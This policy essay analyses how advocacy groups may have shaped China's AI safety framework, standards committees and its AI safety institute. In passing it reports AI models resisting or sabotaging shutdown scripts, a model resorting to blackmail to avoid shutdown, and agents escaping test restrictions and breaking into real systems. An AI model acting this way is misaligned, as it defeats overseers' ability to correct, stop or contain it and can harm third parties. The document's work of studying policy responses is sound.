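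The influence of a shared scientific literature is easier to document. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), a report on AI safety governance, cites two IDAIS statements and much foreign research. Its examples include an experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it faced shutdown. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which introduces the same document to English readers, found Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into" developments abroad. The four people who wrote the CAICT report had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, and the ministries of industry and public security. Researchers like these do not need a foreign organisation to brief them on work they already read.

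Events probably best explain the third version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two incidents from the preceding months. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. TC260's box on models that break out of tests and into real systems reads like a description of such cases. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, gave a similar explanation in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview. He said agents were getting new attention because AI's abilities had made a major jump since late 2025, as models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He had little reason to mention lobbying while explaining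 an official document on state television, but his dates are consistent with events having driven the change.

The remaining explanation is diplomacy. TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and published it in both Chinese and English, so it may have chosen some of the language to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer considered this and concluded that the 2025 version was mainly for domestic readers. The CAC released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, and China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the following week. In 2026, TC260 published its remarks on self-improving AI on the same day that the foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about AI as fear-mongering. If the framework's warnings had been a diplomatic gesture, the diplomats would probably have emphasised them that day.

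These explanations can all be partly true, and an advocacy organisation may also have contributed. For instance, it may have brought the Palisade experiment to an official's attention, or helped a committee member express a worry raised by the summer's incidents. But the term would probably have appeared anyway, so its appearance is weak evidence that an organisation contributed.

### When is a shared term strong evidence?

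A match between an organisation's wording and an official text is most informative when the wording is rare. "Loss of control" is too common to reveal much, but "deep synthesis" was rare enough to be informative. The match should also be specific. Many sources could have produced a warning that AI may escape human control, but only a few could have produced a rule that developers must report a model once it completes a named replication test at a stated success rate.

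An unusual structure that appears in both documents is stronger evidence of influence than a shared term, because people with the same worry often choose the same noun but seldom divide a subject into the same categories or set the same threshold. Shared mistakes can be equally strong evidence. ChinAI noted that CAICT's report describes a game between DeepSeek and ChatGPT as Chinese chess, when it was probably ordinary chess. If a later official document repeated the error, CAICT's report would be the obvious source.

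Influence is also more plausible if the text appears soon after the organisation had contact with the drafters, provided they were still drafting at the time. A short gap is weaker evidence if something else happened in the meantime that could explain the text. An organisation that briefed TC260 in June 2026 on agents escaping from tests would have seen the subject in the framework three months later, but the July and August incidents could have put it there without any briefing. The evaluator also has to look for other likely sources, in Chinese as well as English, because a phrase that seems to come from a foreign report may have been in a Chinese paper for years.

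The yellow and red lines of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI would meet most of these conditions, but TC260 has not based its risk grading on them. In the 2025 version it instead used how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it, and its 2026 principle on grading names the same three factors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator starts with a 20% belief that the two organisations influenced the framework. If a principle on preventing loss of control had an 80% chance of appearing with their influence and a 70% chance without it, finding the principle gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and raises the belief only to 22%. If TC260 had a 20% chance of adopting the organisations' lines and thresholds with their influence and a 0.5% chance without it, finding them would have given a ratio of 40 and raised the belief to 91%. Not finding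 them gives a ratio of 0.8 / 0.995, or about 0.80, and lowers the belief only to 17%, because the organisations could have had influence in many other ways.

By the same standards, the most traceable foreign contribution to the 2026 framework may be the Palisade experiment. TC260 attributed its example of models that modify or disable shutdown scripts only to industry reports. But CAICT had described Palisade's finding in very similar terms eight months earlier, and a sabotaged shutdown script is an unusual detail. Without the experiment, the box might not have included that example, so Palisade probably had a small influence on the text. That influence would have come from publishing a striking result and would not have required contact with Chinese officials. Adding an example to a box is also a much smaller effect than changing what China requires of developers.

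### Wording and priority

Officials can adopt an organisation's language and still care more about other things. TC260 covered nearly thirty risks in its 2025 framework, but Sheehan and Singer did not expect any of the newer ones to displace politically sensitive content as the regulators' main concern.

CAICT has been unusually open about its priorities. In November 2025, two months before the report that cited Palisade, it published another report that scored risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave loss of control over human-level AI medium-to-low priority because it rated the risk as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology as immature. It reserved high priority for severe risks that were likely and already visible in current systems. It gave data leaks by chatbots in some industries medium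 priority, higher than loss of control.

CAICT's low rating was only one think tank's view, and a rating based on low probability can change quickly. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Ten months later, TC260 described recursive self-improvement as having begun. If CAICT accepted that description, it would rank the risk higher under its own method.

The essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 is a more recent guide to official priorities. According to Lee, Chen put political security first among six categories of risk. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and more domestic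 technology. The Straits Times adds that he named advanced American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure.

Lee took the essay as the clearest evidence that the party's immediate concern is its control over information, data and social order. Lee also thought that the Chinese experts who focus on extreme risks have much less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. That seems right about the balance of power, but the essay alone cannot establish it, because a security minister would be expected to start with political security, just as a standards committee would with technical faults. Chen wrote in a journal affiliated with the CAC, which also guided TC260's work on the framework released the next day, so the CAC evidently saw room for both sets of concerns.

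Official publicity for the 2026 framework gave loss of control little attention. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the short release notice, has only the general phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a longer state media report, experts discussed contaminated training data, routine testing and the division of responsibility between government and companies. This focus is understandable, since most companies will have to deal with these parts. Still, an organisation that cited the preface as proof of a new national priority would have to explain why state media gave it so little attention.

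The tests an institution runs are stronger evidence of its priorities than the documents it writes. The safety tests that CAICT helped to launch in April 2024 included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI found that later updates covered less, and that the one for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT acknowledged in its November 2025 report that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on extreme risks and malicious intentions.

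### From the framework to standards and rules

TC260 has begun to turn the framework into standards. In January 2025, four months after the first version, it published a draft list of standards to develop, some of which Concordia AI expected to address loss of control. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the standards from the January plan that had taken effect by October 2025 were about labelling AI-generated content. Regulations already covered labelling, and companies know how to do it. No one yet has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model might escape control, so slower progress on standards for loss of control may reflect technical difficulty as much as low priority.

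The tests that developers must pass before releasing a chatbot to the public have changed less. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 generative AI systems under the 2023 regulation. Concordia AI describes a demanding process that gives regulators access to the model before its release but tests for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company could ignore the framework's warning about AI seizing control and still get its product registered.

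Wen argued that the framework matters even though it is voluntary, because regulators can judge a company's conduct against it. If they do, a sentence in the framework could affect companies without becoming law. Outsiders would find this effect hard to see unless a regulator cited the framework when penalising a company or refusing to register a model.

The closest thing so far to a rule on loss of control is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. The Straits Times reported that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Developers are to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers more to ordinary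 product failures than to a takeover, but the measures would be useful against both. They also go beyond the 2024 framework, which included the takeover scenario but almost no measures for developers to take against it.

Binding law is further off. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. One scholarly proposal would be fairly easy to recognise if it became law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend, under strict conditions, the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. If a future AI law contained that power with similar conditions, Zhou's essay would be a much better lead for tracing influence than the words "loss of control" in any official document.

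## What does an invitation, a committee seat or a printed acknowledgement show?

Invitations, committee seats and lists of drafters are signs of access, and they are better evidence of who spoke to the people who wrote an official text than any phrase in it. An organisation can have influence without access, as Palisade probably did through its shutdown experiment. But an organisation that wants to change a particular clause usually has to reach someone who is drafting it.

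The table orders six common signs of access from the furthest from drafting to the closest.

| Sign | Who decides | Cost to the inviter | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a conference | The organisers | A slot in the programme | Fame, or a wish for foreign faces |
| Hosting a forum at WAIC | The conference organisers | A place on an official programme, and some risk of embarrassment | The host brings well-known speakers and does the work |
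| Joint publication with a state-backed laboratory | The laboratory's leaders | Staff time and reputation | The laboratory already held the view and wanted help |
| Formal advisory post | Senior officials | A lasting association with one person | A long and distinguished career |
| Seat on a standards working group | The standards committee | Very little, if hundreds join | An open call for members |
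| Place on a list of drafters or in an acknowledgement | The committee and the lead drafters | A share of the credit, and perhaps of control over the text | Technical skill, or a commercial interest in the rule |

The advisory post carries the most prestige, but a counsellor can advise senior leaders for years without seeing the draft of a technical standard.

### Three years of forums in Shanghai

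A speaking slot at WAIC is weak evidence of access because the conference has so many speakers. The 2026 conference drew 1,568 experts over four days, including 432 foreign guest speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Fewer organisations host a forum, as Concordia AI did in 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to Concordia AI, Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the 2024 forum. He cited the Bletchley declaration and said the city would support AI safety researchers and explore ways to test large models. The speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Gao Wen, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab closed the forum with a speech that mentioned loss of control.

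Increasingly senior Chinese leaders attended the conference over these years. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening in 2024, the first official of his rank to attend, and returned in 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping came in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Concordia AI called its forum that year the "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum". Bengio, Zhou and Xue spoke again, alongside the United Nations technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. At the conference, Concordia AI also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models.

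Xi's attendance raised the standing of the conference, but it is little evidence of Concordia AI's own standing, because its forum was one of many. In 2025, WAIC had a main forum, two plenary sessions and more than 100 smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 16 of the smaller forums as being on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. Organisations much closer to the state also host such events. Xue's institute at Tsinghua drew more than 300 people to its own governance forum in 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

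The guest list for Concordia AI's 2024 forum is more interesting than the fact that Concordia hosted it. In March 2026, TC260 chose two of the speakers to help lead its new AI safety working group, Zhou as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs. Two other speakers, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, probably helped draft a national standard on generative AI, since their names appear on its list of drafters. The forum took place after TC260 published a draft of that standard in May 2024 and before the final version came out in April 2025, when the text could still change.

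Concordia AI can evidently bring the right people together, but it is much less clear that it changed their minds. Anyone organising a serious forum on AI safety in China would have invited several of the same people, and they came to present views they already held. Gao had published his warning about an intelligence explosion three years earlier. Zhang pointed out in her speech the limits of governing AI by categories of risk, an approach that many AI safety organisations favour.

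### Joint work and advisory posts

A joint publication commits the partner to more than a forum does. In its 2025 risk framework with Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab set out red lines and early warning signs for deception, self-replication and other dangers. A companion report tested 18 models against them. The lab would have to explain itself if it later ignored its own red lines, so it had a reason to choose its co-author carefully.

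But the idea of yellow and red lines may not have come from Concordia AI. Zhou had suggested such lines at WAIC in 2024, together with his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in step with capabilities. Concordia AI may have helped turn a general idea into specific thresholds, which would be a real contribution to the laboratory's work. At WAIC 2025, an official from China's main economic planning agency singled out the 45-degree law as an example of Chinese thinking about the safety of advanced AI.

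Shanghai AI Lab's work also does not necessarily shape government policy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes the lab as perhaps the most capable evaluator of advanced models in China. It reports little public evidence that the lab could demand access to companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affected whether regulators approved a model.

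Advisory posts go to individuals, so an organisation can benefit from one only through the person who holds it. Xue, for example, is a counsellor to the State Council. The premier appoints these counsellors, usually late in a distinguished career, and the government thereby takes some responsibility for their conduct. The appointment is good evidence that leaders trust Xue, but poor evidence that they adopted any particular proposal of his, and still weaker evidence of influence for an organisation that invites him to speak.

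Even an invitation from China's top leaders does not show what the speaker told them or who influenced the speaker's views. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI. Three months later, at WAIC's main forum, he warned that self-improving AI could develop beyond what people can foresee and control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of advanced AI. He may have given the Politburo the same warning, or he may have come to that view afterwards. Even if he did warn the Politburo, an organisation claiming some of the credit would still have to show that it had persuaded him.

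### How TC260 fills its committees

A working group is closer to the drafting of standards than any forum is. TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then, the committee had handled most AI safety standards in a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* records that the committee invited organisations to apply for membership the same day.

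WG9 studies existing AI safety standards, proposes which new ones China needs, and works on them. In April TC260 set out six priorities for the year, as *AI Safety in China #26* reported:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- AI services that imitate people
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

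None of these is specifically about loss of control, although work on agents or guardrails could include it. At the group's first meeting, Zhou also raised the possibility of countries recognising one another's test results.

TC260 kept its leadership much more closed than its membership. Zhou runs a state-backed laboratory, and all four vice-chairs come from state bodies, including CNCERT, the national team that responds to cyber incidents. Their seats are far stronger evidence of access than ordinary membership, though insiders like these already have access through their jobs.

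In the spring, Concordia AI announced in the newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that TC260 had admitted it to WG9. This is a real gain for an independent organisation, which can now learn about proposed standards early and comment on them from inside. But membership is only weak evidence of influence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because TC260 recruited by open call and a similarly active organisation without influence could easily be a member too. More than 200 organisations sent people to the working group's meeting in May.

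Membership is also too recent to explain anything in the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and the third came out only a few months after it began.

TC260 also recruits experts for individual standards. In the autumn of 2025 it was inviting them to help develop a standard on classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards project. The framework had just set out five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". Someone had to decide which systems belonged in the top level, and a safety organisation in the drafting group could have more effect than it would through years of conference speeches. But volunteering through an open call is easy, and TC260 and the lead drafters can ignore a volunteer's suggestions.

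### Names on a list

Chinese national standards print the names of the organisations and people who drafted them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard on generative AI services that Zhang and Wang probably helped to draft, lists 41 organisations and more than 80 people. Of the organisations, 23 are companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, and eight are universities. The other ten are government bodies, state research institutes and laboratories. The list includes no foreign organisations or advocacy groups.

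A place on this list shows that an organisation took part, but not what it did. The standard requires, for instance, that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed types of risk. The companies on the list have to meet that threshold, so they had good reason to join the drafting and argue for a figure they could reach. One of them may have changed the number, and another may have opposed the whole requirement and lost, but both would be listed in the same way.

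If five of the 41 organisations each made a difference that nobody else would have made, an organisation picked at random from the list would have about a 12% chance (5/41) of being one of them. That is probably much higher than the chance for an organisation that took no part, but it is still far too low to support a claim of influence without evidence about a particular clause.

Absence from the list is also weak evidence that an organisation had no influence. CAICT is not on it, although its specialists had worked closely with the CAC on AI for years. An unlisted organisation could have influenced the standard through a listed drafter, public comments, or the earlier technical document on which TC260 based it.

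The acknowledgements in TC260's framework are less specific than a standard's list of drafters. Sheehan and Singer write that those acknowledged in the 2025 version include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, CNCERT organised the work. In the preface to the 2026 version, which also ends with acknowledgements, TC260 wrote that it had brought together specialist bodies, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. An independent organisation could count as a specialist body or a research institute, but most of the contributors described either belong to the state or sell AI.

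CNCERT is a useful comparison when assessing a smaller organisation. It organised the 2025 framework, is listed second among the drafters of the generative AI standard and has a vice-chair in WG9. An organisation with one acknowledgement and a seat among 200 others has much less access.

### Invitations as display

A government may invite outsiders less for their advice than to look open, learn what foreigners think, or lend its proposals legitimacy. Chinese officials are fairly frank about wanting to look open. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), a vice-mayor called the World AI Conference a "window" and a "bridge" for global consultation. DigiChina's *Forum* described the 2026 conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch its model of AI development.

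Critics of official talks between the United States and China make a harsher version of the argument. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises their view as being that Beijing will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaining about export controls. The article accepts that this may be true, but adds that China has also become more attentive to AI's risks. If governments can use formal talks this way, they can certainly use a forum, which commits them to nothing.

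Local leaders also have a political motive for hosting conferences. Graylin and colleagues reported that regional leaders in China are accountable for jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A conference of famous scientists helps Shanghai with at least two of these, regardless of what the scientists say about loss of control.

The lists of names fit the display theory quite well. Foreign contributors appear in reports written for an international audience. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* names contributors from universities in Brazil and Moscow. A report on global AI standards that CAICT led for the same conference in November 2025 names staff from a European Union standards project and from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The domestic standard on generative AI, which companies have to follow,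 lists no foreign organisation.

However, a state that wanted only to look open would have little reason to put outsiders on a committee that few people abroad have heard of. TC260 gains almost no publicity from having Concordia AI in WG9, and each extra participant can slow the drafting down. Repeated invitations are somewhat stronger evidence than a single one, because the inviter has heard the guest and asked again. But after the first year, renewing a forum may be mostly habit, so three forums are less than three times as much evidence as one.

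A host who wants information has to listen, unlike one who wants an audience or a respectable guest. A state that invites an organisation in order to learn from it therefore gives it a chance of influence, even if the state only meant to gather intelligence. At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, for example, foreign speakers described how France, Singapore and the United States were approaching AI safety. Chinese regulators could have found that useful without any intention of changing course, but the information might still have changed what they did.

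An invitation may also reflect general reputation, even when the inviter is sincere. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, on the steering committee of an international scientific exchange on AI safety, alongside Xue, Zhou, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The organisers in Singapore had no need to display China's openness, so they presumably thought Tse had something to offer. Chinese hosts may invite him for the same reason, even if he has not yet influenced anything in Beijing.

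### When the invitations stop

Losing an invitation can be more informative than receiving another one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that officials value an organisation's advice. If officials do value it, the organisers invite the organisation's forum back next year with probability 0.9. If officials don't, the organisers still invite it back with probability 0.75, because they are used to it and it draws an audience. A renewal has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 and raises the evaluator's estimate only to about 34%. A cancellation has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 and lowers the estimate to about 15%.

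The evaluator has to check whether other organisations also lost their places. A cancellation would reveal little about one organisation if the police had tightened the rules for every event with foreign speakers. It would reveal a good deal, including what the authorities are unwilling to hear, if only one host was dropped soon after publishing something awkward and the other safety forums went ahead. An organisation might also lose its place because it had pressed officials effectively and made enemies, so a cancellation doesn't prove that it never had influence.

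A change in who sits on a committee does not necessarily mean that anyone has lost influence. In 2024 the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and Zeng Yi both sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. When the UN appointed its new scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the two Chinese members were Song Haitao and Wang Jian, whom *AI Safety in China #26* describes as oriented towards applying AI and building capacity. This is weak evidence that Beijing had moved away from scholars who warn of extreme risks, because the panel has a different task from the advisory body, its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN General Assembly approved them. Wang had also signed a declaration urging cooperation on AI safety.

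### The price of keeping a seat

An organisation that fears losing its access may start to say what its hosts want to hear. Graylin left WAIC 2026 thinking that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about controlling information and content. He expected proposals about loss of control to get little support, and thought that proposals for stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks might do better. Triolo, who was also there, thought that official views of safety were beginning to broaden. If Graylin is right, an organisation in WG9 has a strong incentive to talk about hackers there and to discuss AI takeover only in its English-language reports.

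Choosing a framing that officials will accept can be sensible. Many safeguards against misuse also help against an AI system that acts on its own, and a modest standard may be more useful than an alarming speech. But the organisation risks changing its goal along with its language. If it once wanted limits on self-improving AI and now celebrates a standard on data security, it may have gained a committee seat because it stopped asking for anything difficult, in which case the state influenced the organisation.

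The public evidence on Concordia AI is mixed but does not suggest a retreat. At WAIC 2026, Tse told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection. Those are safe subjects there, but they were also the obvious ones that summer, after AI agents had broken into real systems. In May, after joining WG9, Concordia AI published a report whose title said that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". That is fairly blunt for a new member of a government standards group, though a public report does not show what Concordia AI's staff are willing to say inside the group.

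## Did advocates bring about China's AI safety institute?

Founding an institution usually requires more of a government than issuing an invitation or granting a committee seat, so a new institution should be better evidence of influence. CnAISDA is the obvious test. Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that work to reduce AI risks.

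The fullest account of CnAISDA's founding is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie study that drew on dozens of interviews. They called the institute a "significant victory" for a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who spend effort and reputation to get an idea or institution adopted. But they thought the government had probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

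### From Bletchley to Paris

Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. In May 2023 several prominent Chinese academics and industry figures, including Zeng Yi, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. That November, China attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think these institutes gave the worried Chinese experts a model to adapt.

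The experts soon had a diplomatic argument for an institute as well. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that foreign contacts told the Chinese side it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to found one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it.

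Much of the competition took place in public. In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". At a Beijing conference that month, Chinese speakers responded warmly when Max Tegmark's comments led to talk of a Chinese institute. After the party's plenary meeting in July called for AI safety oversight, some observers thought the leadership might want such an institute. A Shanghai group opened that month, and Zeng's Beijing institute followed in September. Several websites claimed to represent the national body.

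None of them had settled the matter by November, when the network met in San Francisco without China as a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. Observers offered three explanations for why China was not a member: its bureaucracy had been slow, the organisers had wanted like-minded countries, or Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

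The government eventually supported a coalition of Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the think tank CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai group were not included, although Zeng took part through his post at the Institute of Automation. Singer and colleagues suggest that a coalition spared the government from choosing a winner.

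They found CCID the most surprising member. It sits under the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and had done little work on AI. It may have joined to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development among people who worried about safety.

### What each explanation predicts

If advocates had convinced China's leaders that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, the leaders would probably have created a body able to act on that risk in China. A name, a website and some respected scientists would have been enough if the leaders mainly wanted to be represented at foreign meetings.

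| | If leaders shared the advocates' worry | If leaders wanted a seat abroad | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | Its own | Little or none | None as of October 2025 |
| Mandate | Reducing risks within China | Speaking for China | Mostly speaking for China |
| Testing | Its own tests of Chinese models | Members' existing tests | Members' existing tests |
| Domestic authority | Access to models, or a formal say in regulation | None needed | None apparent |
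| Subject | Catastrophic risks | Whatever foreign institutes discuss | Catastrophic risks, misuse and development |

CnAISDA's resources fit the diplomatic explanation much better. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had a separate budget, staff or research team, and its website was only in English. That October they found, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that it still lacked all of these, as well as a Chinese-language site. They described it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and said a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence that China's leaders cared about the risks of advanced AI.

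Most of CnAISDA's known activity has also been aimed at foreigners. In July 2025 it organised the first plenary session on AI safety at WAIC. Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed this before.

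The session's most concrete product was a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. CAICT and an industry alliance had drawn up the original. The new version added a pledge to take part in international dialogues on AI safety and broadened the pledge on research into advanced AI, without defining the risks it referred to. Concordia AI counted five new signatories alongside the original 17, but according to the AI Frontiers article, DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round.

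A year later, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at WAIC for more than 70 people. They included members of British, American and Singaporean delegations, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's safety tests and warned of "long-horizon loss of control". A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a model for judging how mature an organisation's safety work is. The technical material was serious, but CnAISDA's own members had produced it.

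The coalition's rivals and its members' own projects also remained separate from it. CAICT invited companies to its 2026 safety assessments under its own name, and Zeng's Beijing institute helped to organise a March 2026 symposium on the risks of advanced AI with the World Internet Conference (2026).

Domestic authority stayed with the CAC, which runs the compulsory testing of AI models, and with TC260. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, who help lead TC260's working group on AI safety, both appear on CnAISDA's website. The government evidently valued their expertise, but used it in a body under the regulator instead of giving CnAISDA a role in setting standards. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government. He found it unclear whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members.

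In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the planned US–China talks on AI, judged that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September the minister of state security called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He would have had less reason to do so if CnAISDA were already doing that.

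Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely. There might be a 20% chance that the leaders would leave the new body without staff or a budget for eight months if they mainly shared the advocates' worry, and a 70% chance if they mainly wanted a seat abroad. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the evaluator's belief that the leaders shared the worry from 50% to about 22%. These figures are invented, but it is difficult to choose plausible ones that would raise that belief.

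### A cheap institution can still be a victory

That calculation is about the leaders' motives, not the advocates' influence. Advocates who knew that the leadership cared most about economic growth would sensibly have asked for something cheap and presented it as good diplomacy. The lack of a budget is therefore almost no evidence of whether their effort made a difference, which depends on what China would have done without them.

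China might well have founded some counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes even without the advocates. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by the Paris summit, and China had wanted a leading role in global AI governance since at least 2017. So CnAISDA's existence is weak evidence that advocates brought it about.

On the other hand, the government does not seem to have been in much of a hurry. If it had badly wanted an invitation to San Francisco, it could have settled the rivalry between the competing bodies before November 2024. It can move more decisively when AI diplomacy is a priority. In July 2026, as Graylin and colleagues reported, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Wang Yi signed for China, and Xi presented the organisation in a speech the next day. Its main purpose is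 to help developing countries use AI. Joining a Western-led network on AI safety looks like a minor aim by comparison, and so more likely to need somebody to push for it.

The advocates' influence is easiest to see in what CnAISDA says about risk. By early 2025, governments were talking less about catastrophe. When France and India announced their own institutes that January, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. But CnAISDA's founding document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. If the government had wanted only to fit in at Paris, a document about development and inclusion would have been enough. Yao and Xue Lan, who both spoke at the launch, had co-written the 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control. The document probably includes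 the passages on red lines and warning thresholds because of them or people close to them.

It is still a modest achievement. The document is not binding, and the Chinese version is slightly weaker because it refers to early warning (预警) about such systems and has no word for "thresholds". The advocates also took care to present the association as official policy. Xue said that it would help carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account of the launch by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The advocates most likely won only permission to talk about extinction on China's behalf.

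Advocates may also have influenced the institution's form. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA took five months later. That is a much closer match than a shared worry about loss of control. But Zeng may have been describing a plan that officials had already chosen. A website with the same Chinese name was also online that month, and it listed no people or organisations.

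Singer and colleagues went further, suggesting that the group might be influencing Xi himself. They cited an April 2025 Politburo session on AI, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But CnAISDA was only two months old then. The revised national emergency plan had already, in February, listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, and Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, came from a university outside the coalition. The session is therefore poor evidence that the new association influenced Xi, though its members may have reached him through their older connections.

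### Credit for outsiders

Outside China, the British and American governments have the strongest claim to have brought about the institute. If they had not founded their own institutes, China would have had nothing to match, and the planned network gave it a reason to act quickly. Britain also invited China to Bletchley despite considerable opposition. Both governments could have had this influence without intending China to build an institute of its own.

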